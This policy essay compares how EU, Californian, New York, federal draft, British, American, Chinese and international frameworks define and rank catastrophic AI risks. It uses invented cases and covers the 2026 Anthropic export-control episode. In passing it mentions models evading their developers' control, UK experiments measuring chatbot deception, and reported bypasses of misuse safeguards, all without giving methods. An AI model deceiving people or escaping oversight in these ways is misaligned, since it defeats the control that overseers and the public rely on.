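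The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. With so few staff, the office will probably look first at cyberattack and loss of control, especially after the summer's security incidents.

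On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler treats them as a sign of active enforcement. As of early December, however, the Office does not appear to have announced any decision about a risk outside the Code's four categories. There is also little sign that providers are adding risks voluntarily. OpenAI's compliance document, for instance, includes only those four categories.

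The Commission itself describes the law more broadly. According to Xinhua, when it announced the start of enforcement, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A press announcement doesn't settle the meaning of Article 3(65), but the Commission would find it awkward, having made one, to accept a report that never mentioned those rights.

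高 reports that members of the public can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, and that whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models have separate channels. Someone who believes that a provider wrongly dismissed discrimination could use the public channel, but might have to complain without seeing the provider's reasons, because the analysis goes to the AI Office and in March 2025 the drafters cut back the duty to publish.

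## American statutes: counting deaths and dollars

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt or the value of the property lost. This leaves less room for argument than the EU's definition of systemic risk, which contains no numbers, so lawyers can dispute whether almost any large harm meets it. New York adopted California's definition in 2026, and that autumn Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill that it showed to members of Congress.

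### What California counts

Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or there is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

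- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough. The law sets no minimum probability. A developer that puts the chance of such an event at 1 in 10,000 a year must decide for itself whether that risk is "material".

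Read literally, the cyberattack clause does not cover attacks in which people closely supervise the model. If a gang used a model to break into a hospital network, choosing the target and approving each step, the clause would not apply, however many patients died. The legislators may have intended something broader, because the Act's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" without any condition about supervision.

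The Act excludes information that the public could already get in much the same form without using foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. This is a fairly strict test of marginal risk, because a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

California's definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion probably reflects the limits on a state's power to regulate federal agencies, but it means that a lawful U.S. military operation that relied on a frontier model could kill thousands of people without meeting the definition. The exclusion doesn't cover state police forces or foreign governments.

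The Act also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. A loss in the value of equity does not count either, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee, which lists this exclusion among the late amendments. Without it, a sharp fall in share prices could have qualified as a catastrophe.

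Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage any risk that meets the definition. They must summarise their assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. If such a harm happens, they must report it within 15 days. The Act does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. Legislators decided how bad a harm must be and how it must come about, but they left developers to set the capability thresholds at which safeguards begin.

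Some incidents are reportable even when the harm is well below the main threshold. A single injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model or from theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a group gets a model's help to make a nerve agent, releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. This is one incident with more than 50 victims, and a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. The remaining question is what kind of help the model gave. The exclusion for public information applies if the model only repeated what chemistry journals had already published. But if it worked out why the group's attempts kept failing, it probably gave expert-level assistance that no publication contained.

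If the same group asks the model to help plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, and 60 people die, the case falls outside the definition even though the death toll is the same. The deciding difference is that ordinary explosives are not a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon. The case doesn't qualify on other grounds either, because people directed the attack and the model never evaded anyone's control.

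Suppose a faulty update leads a chatbot to repeatedly tell people with heart attack symptoms to rest at home, and 60 of them die over a year. These deaths may not meet the Act's requirement of a "single incident", but the Act does not define the phrase, so a lawyer could argue that the update was one incident with 60 victims. The time between the deaths would not necessarily matter, since a single virus release could also take a year to kill 60 people.

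The argument would still fail, because bad medical advice is not one of the listed pathways. A doctor who gave it might be guilty of negligence or even manslaughter, but the statute names only murder, assault, extortion and theft. The developer could also reasonably deny that it had lost control of the model, and then it would not have to report any of the deaths under this law.

In the third case, thousands of employers replace clerks with a model, and the clerks lose $5 billion in wages. That is five times the financial threshold, but the Act counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible, such as a debt or a patent, but pay someone has yet to earn is not ordinarily their property. The losses also come from the employers' separate decisions, all presumably lawful.

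The result would change if the model, acting without supervision, broke into a payroll company and stole $5 billion in wages that employers had already set aside. This would clearly qualify because it would be theft of property in a single incident, even though the clerks might be just as poor as in the previous example.

### How the figures changed

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, had a lower financial threshold than SB 53 and did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It covered CBRN weapons that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or unsupervised crimes by a model that caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Unlike SB 53, it also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so someone could have argued for including a danger that the legislators had not foreseen.

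An April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have allowed damage from related cyberattacks to be counted together toward the total. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications. According to another analysis for the California Assembly, operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down the resources those customers used.

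In a letter quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic instead proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than decide in advance what precautions they must take. This makes some sense when nobody knows which precautions are best. But deterrence works badly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the deaths of a million people. Legislators accepted part of the request in August 2024 and dropped the Frontier Model Division.

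Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The experts did not propose a threshold for deaths or financial losses. They did discuss systemic risks, such as disruption to the labour market, alongside malicious use and malfunctions. In the findings of SB 53, the legislators credit the report but mention only catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", leaving out systemic risks, the category where the clerks' lost wages would have fitted best.

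An earlier analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By the time Newsom signed the bill, legislators had lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. They had also narrowed the law by adding the exclusions, giving smaller developers lighter duties, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those in which someone was harmed.

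Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, while sparing start-ups and smaller companies. That is a fair argument, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. It also suggests that the law did not require the largest developers to change very much.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

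Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported a complaint that the changes were made at the urging of "wealthy and powerful AI developers". Hochul and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording. The legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. They also got a dedicated office that can issue rules and is funded by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

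Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the law now has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The rewrite therefore roughly halved the number of victims needed to meet that definition, even though critics saw it as a victory for the companies. The fight in New York seems to have been mainly about developers' obligations and who would enforce them, and much less about how many deaths make a catastrophe.

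### The gap between the law and OpenAI's framework

OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far higher than the threshold in any of these bills. The table divides the lowest natural reading of OpenAI's threshold, 2,000 people and $200 billion, by the threshold in each bill.

| Document | People | Money | OpenAI's threshold is higher by |
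|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | "Mass casualties", no figure | $500 million | 400 times for money |
| SB 53, earlier version, 2025 | More than 100 | $1 billion | 20 times for people, 200 for money |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 40 times for people, 200 for money |
| RAISE Act, passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion | 20 times for people, 200 for money |
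| RAISE Act, amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 40 times for people, 200 for money |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 40 times for people, 200 for money |

The gap between California's and OpenAI's thresholds is much wider for money than for people. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, steals $30 billion from a bank in one attack. The loss would be 30 times California's financial threshold but well below OpenAI's.

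Some of the difference is reasonable, because the documents attach different consequences to a catastrophe. In California, a developer has to assess and report on risks above the threshold, while OpenAI may have to delay a release or stop work on a model. A low threshold makes more sense when it triggers only assessment and reporting. The gap is harder to justify when a company uses the higher figure to decide which harms deserve its best safeguards, because reporting may do little to protect the people who would die in a smaller disaster.

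### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed requiring developers to test their models for "a defined set of catastrophic risks". Quartz (2026) lists four: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI-accelerated AI development. The government would have legal authority to block or delay a release that posed such a risk. OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let outside evaluators block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

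Anthropic then turned its framework into a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the bill's main test, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

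This test uses California's figures, but it is much harder to meet because the risk must be "imminent" rather than "material". Suppose testers find that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, but nobody knows of a group planning to try. The risk is foreseeable and material, but the government would struggle to show that it was imminent. By the time it could, someone might already have a copy of the model.

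The draft's list of grounds for blocking a model is also shorter than the one in June because it omits AI-accelerated development. The draft addresses automated research elsewhere, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, counts those provisions among its strengths. But Anthropic treats automated research as a priority threat in its own policy partly because of what might follow from it, and a count of deaths from one imminent event captures that danger poorly.

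Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department would then have to persuade a federal court to issue an order. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

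The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. Hashim compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would also override most such state laws, but it sets licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

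Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson defending the draft as "sensible policies". After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the threshold came directly from California law and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. He added that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or replace the government's other powers, including export controls.

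*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Cimino's statement, describes the Californian figures as a political compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower thresholds, and the industry, which wanted higher ones. Mowshowitz thinks the balance of power has since shifted, partly because incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face have given the worried side real examples to cite. He seems right about the politics. Copying a compromise from 2025 saves time, but a figure that legislators accepted for a reporting law may not be a good one for deciding when a government may stop a model.

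### The argument over a fixed number

The best argument for a numerical threshold is that everyone knows it in advance. If a statute said only "serious harm", lawyers might demand a full catastrophic assessment for every product defect or see no need for any, depending on how cautious they were. A shared threshold also lets a developer write one set of documents for California and New York. Hochul's complaint about specificity was reasonable to that extent.

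A numerical threshold also limits what officials can do. This matters most for the power to block models, which a hostile administration could use to punish a company it disliked. Cimino argued that this power needed safeguards against abuse, and Mowshowitz accepts that the danger is serious. He points out that the government had already forced one Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market in an improvised way that damaged relations with American allies. He would let the government take a model down first, then require it to defend the decision quickly in court. Hashim, less charitably, sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch".

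But a threshold gives much less certainty before a disaster than after one, when a court can count the victims. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't tell whether the worst plausible misuse would hurt 45 people or 55, and it also has to decide how probable a "material" risk is. Most of the uncertainty in these assessments is about whether the event will happen at all, and the threshold doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

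The death threshold also does little to spare small companies. They escape most of SB 53 because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with large revenues. California could lower the death threshold to ten without bringing any start-ups under the law, although large developers would have more scenarios to assess.

Nobody has explained why the line should be at 50, either, and the findings in SB 53 give no reason for it. This is a weak objection on its own, since any line would be somewhat arbitrary, and a speed limit is useful even though 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than 30. The invented cases suggest a better objection, which is that the conditions attached to the number exclude more than the number does. If California cut the threshold from 50 people to five, the law would still not cover the 60 heart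 patients, the clerks, or the victims of the ordinary bomb.

In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, calls Anthropic's draft "a bad joke" and rejects the idea that AI companies should write their own laws. His objection applies with more force to the imminence requirement, which is not in California's definition, than to the federal figures, which elected legislators in two states had already adopted.

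A statutory definition is also hard to change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers and recommend updates, but it has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can issue rules, so it might at least clarify what a "single incident" is. Anthropic's draft would override most state laws on frontier AI and would not let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stronger. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

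## Government institutes and security agencies: lists that follow their mandates

Governments also choose between harms when they decide what their own experts will study. Britain's AI Security Institute, which says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, devotes none of those resources to harms outside its remit. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, but it tests leading models before the public can use them, and ministers rely on it for advice on what to worry about.

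### Britain takes bias out of the remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the body as the AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to The Independent, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

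The government's statements about the institute's remit are hard to reconcile. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later said in a statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). But Sunak had explicitly included bias in the remit, so either the remit had changed or the institute had never done part of what he promised.

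In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but did not say how he knew this. His better argument was that his department already dealt with bias elsewhere, and he cited its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination.

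This division of labour is reasonable up to a point, because experts on weapons and hacking have no special insight into unfair lending. But Kyle did not describe either programme as testing new models before release. The institute does test them, so it could look for the kind of bias that, as critics of the EU Code pointed out, comes from the model itself.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It warned that frontier models can themselves threaten national security, because they have cyber vulnerabilities that the armed forces would inherit.

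### A broad idea of security

The renamed institute still studies much that few people would call security. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The societal resilience work covers people relying too heavily on AI, markets becoming unstable as AI agents interact, and economic trouble from changes in the labour market.

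The institute's work on human influence covers persuasion, deception and the emotional bonds people form with chatbots. In one experiment, a "detective" chats with another player, who either tells the truth or lies, and tries to work out that player's gender. A chatbot can take either part, so researchers can see how well it deceives people and how well it reads them. The institute has also published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. The British government has therefore kept measuring persuasion, a danger that OpenAI dropped from its main framework.

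The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models particularly worsen, and that a government research body is well suited to reduce. It doesn't explain why instability in the labour market meets these criteria but large-scale discrimination doesn't. The most likely explanation is that ministers had excluded bias before anyone applied the criteria.

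The list is still broader than most companies', especially on crime. Most developers leave fraud and child sexual abuse out of their frameworks, but Britain treats both as security problems because the police and the Home Office deal with them every day.

The government also deals with some harms by legislating instead of testing. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister (Narayan, 2026) cited a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. Like the EU's similar ban, this suits a harm that everyone can recognise. A ban is less useful for discrimination, which is already illegal in many settings but hard for a victim to detect.

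Loss of control has since moved to the top of the government's concerns. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to protect essential services against it. They also wanted a way to report near misses. In November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

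### The American institute and "demonstrable risks"

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute four months after Britain renamed its own. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate AI abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

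The scientific-sounding word "demonstrable" explains little about the list. Nobody has carried out a catastrophic attack with an AI-designed pathogen, so the word must refer to abilities that testers can show in a model, not to harms people have already suffered. Testers can also show that a model treats otherwise identical job applicants differently because of their names, but the list leaves out discrimination because the centre's evaluations are about national security. The list also omitted loss of control, which the British tests of July 2026 have since made easier to demonstrate.

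The centre also had duties that had little to do with protecting people from AI. Lutnick wanted it to assess foreign competitors' progress, look for backdoors in their systems, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure American dominance of international standards. Those duties gave it reason to look harder for dangers in a Chinese model than in an American one.

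The US centre's name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore know much less than they did in 2025 about which harms it studies.

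### Twelve risks from an earlier administration

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a much broader list in July 2024. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, wrote this profile of generative AI under an executive order from President Biden. They named twelve risks:

- CBRN information or capabilities
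- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes excessive trust in a system
- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
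- problems in the supply chain of models, data and components

NIST's list of twelve risks sets no threshold for deaths or damage. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. A hospital buying a chatbot, for example, has more reason to worry about confident falsehoods and leaked patient records than about nerve agents. The list omits loss of control, which shows that even a long list can leave out a risk that later becomes a government's main concern.

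President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, he told NIST in his AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the parent framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's website, a revised version is in progress. The instruction did not cover the profile, but three of the profile's twelve risks overlap with those subjects. The profile, written for an administration with different priorities, remains available as voluntary guidance.

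The list changed in 2025 because an election changed who controlled it, not because anyone had discovered that misinformation was harmless. Voters are entitled to change a government's priorities, and a public instruction to delete particular subjects is at least easy to see and dispute. But because an election can change an official list, it is not necessarily better evidence of how dangerous something is than a company's list.

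### China's list

China published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* on 15 September 2025. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a technical document from a standards committee. The framework can shape later rules but isn't a law.

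Much of the list would be familiar to an American or European developer. It covers cyberattacks, discrimination, crime, the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so the second concern applies to China's own products as well as foreign ones.

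Sheehan and Singer also describe the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on risks from information content. Western lists also include misinformation, but Chinese regulations on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power and require respect for "core socialist values". Under these rules, a chatbot's accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably count as a safety failure. The same category name therefore covers both dangers to the public and dangers to the government's hold on power.

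Other entries reflect China's position in the world. The framework's 2024 first edition warned that foreign export restrictions could cut off supplies of chips and software. The American centre looks for hidden weaknesses in Chinese models. Each government has good reason for its concern, but neither concern would be near the top of a list written for humanity as a whole.

Framework 2.0 covers social effects such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots, and it explores ways of grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project, says the framework makes detailed recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The framework can cover this much because it is a guide to governing AI in general, not only the most capable models.

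### The scientists' list

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, comes closest to a list that no single government or company controls. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The British government commissioned the report, which makes no policy recommendations, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

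Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three groups by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers crime and harmful AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and human autonomy, which can follow from widespread use even when nobody means harm and every system works as intended.

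This last group is the main reason the report is broader than most company lists. A developer usually wants to know whether one model would make one terrible event more likely. A gradual loss of jobs or independence is hard to trace to a single release, and it is even harder to say which release the company should have stopped. Bengio and colleagues can include such risks anyway, because they are reviewing evidence rather than deciding what to release, and they can list a risk without requiring anyone to adopt safeguards against it.

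Even so, their list has become shorter. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition dropped those sections and concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. That is a defensible way to keep a long review manageable, but it means readers can't treat the omission of bias as a scientific finding that bias matters less.

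The table compares the five lists. "No" means that the harm has no entry of its own.

| Harm | British institute | American centre, June 2025 | NIST profile, 2024 | China's Framework 2.0 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
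| Manipulation or misinformation | Yes | Only foreign influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All five documents include weapons and cyberattack, which is decent evidence that these dangers matter to governments with very different interests. Only the two documents that guide the use of AI across the economy include discrimination. The other three focus on national security or the most advanced models, so they mostly leave that issue to others.

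### June 2026: a decision without a list

On 12 June 2026 the US government acted against a danger from AI without relying on any published list. Export rules normally describe controlled goods in published regulations, but the Commerce Department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it directly that it needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed such a letter to Anthropic. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

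Anthropic had released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5, to the public that week. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that the letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and that the company took both models offline. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The government didn't publish its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's account, in which officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, so the feared misuse was probably cyberattacks, a harm the company's policy does not list. Anthropic publicly disagreed with how the government handled the matter.

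Officials published no standard that the models had failed. They did not say how much damage they feared, how likely it was, or how well safeguards would have to resist attempts to bypass them. The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. It was unclear what changes or assurances had satisfied officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Other developers could have learned almost nothing from the episode about how to avoid similar controls.

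Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented and questioned whether the law allows the government to decide who may use an AI system.

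Acting this way has some justification in an emergency. Officials who learn that criminals can get past a model's safeguards shouldn't have to hold a consultation before acting, and publishing the method would help the criminals. But the officials could have kept the method secret and still said what kind of failure justifies a withdrawal. They could also have explained afterwards why the danger had passed.

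The legal tool did not match the danger very closely, either. An American criminal could use the same trick to bypass the safeguards, but the letter restricted only foreigners because export law governs foreign access. Americans also lost access to the models only because of how Anthropic complied.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing models. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August. It covers models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework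 for testing AI models remains hidden*, and was still refusing to release information about it in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

California's law defines catastrophic risk but doesn't give the state power to stop a release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department was able to take two models off the market without having published any definition of catastrophic risk. For 18 days, a cabinet secretary decided which harm was serious enough to justify this, and Anthropic's own list of harms did not affect the decision.

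### Scoring different harms on one scale

Britain already has a method for comparing harms as different as a flood and a terrorist attack. For each risk in its National Risk Register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. They score its impact from 0 to 5 in seven areas: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They combine these scores into an overall impact score and separately estimate how likely the scenario is.

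A cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026 shows why this could be useful. The attack forced services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Such an attack need not kill anyone or destroy $1 billion of property, so it could easily fall below the thresholds in the American statutes. On the register's scale, it would still score for disrupting an essential service and perhaps for damaging national security. Election manipulation could also score in several areas, without assessors having to assume that it would lead to a war.

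Using the scale still requires value judgements, because someone has to decide how many days without benefit payments are as bad as a given number of deaths, and how to combine the seven scores. But these judgements are easier to challenge when the scores for deaths, money and public services are separate, because a critic can accept the score for economic damage and dispute the rest.

The method works less well for harms with no clear beginning. Thousands of unfair loan decisions spread over ten years do not make a good worst-case scenario, and none of the seven areas is specifically about rights. The register also looks ahead only two years for malicious attacks and five for other events, which is a short time to catch a slow harm. Its 2023 edition treated AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem, and described it without scoring it.

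## Civil-society threat lists: rights, extinction and present injury

Campaign groups, charities and independent researchers also publish lists of the harms they want governments and companies to prioritise. None of them can block a model's release, and they disagree with one another about as much as they do with the companies. A digital-rights group may list discrimination first, while researchers worried about human extinction may start with loss of control over AI, and labour activists may start with the pay of the people who label training data.

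### Discrimination, surveillance and abuse

In comments on the first draft of the EU Code, CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked for a wider entry on discrimination. It also wanted developers to treat child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance as systemic risks. The group relied mainly on published research, such as studies of racial bias in medical answers and in hiring. It described itself as a human-rights organisation but did not say who funds it.

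CDT Europe accepts that a ranking should combine likelihood with severity, much as Anthropic does. But it wants evidence that a harm is likely before giving it priority, so it reaches nearly the opposite order, and it called the draft's order "backwards". At the time, it saw no clear evidence that models greatly increased the danger of biological weapons or cyberattack. Models have since broken into a real company's systems, so its judgement about cyberattack now looks wrong, but its point about existing harms doesn't depend on any forecast.

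CDT Europe also objected to covering only "large-scale" discrimination, arguing that such a qualifier could give harms to small minorities lower priority, even though protecting minorities is the main purpose of the right to non-discrimination. Suppose welfare offices use a model that keeps misjudging claims from people who speak a language with 20,000 speakers. The harm could reach most of that community and still look small next to a national population. This is a strong argument against measuring every harm by the number of people affected.

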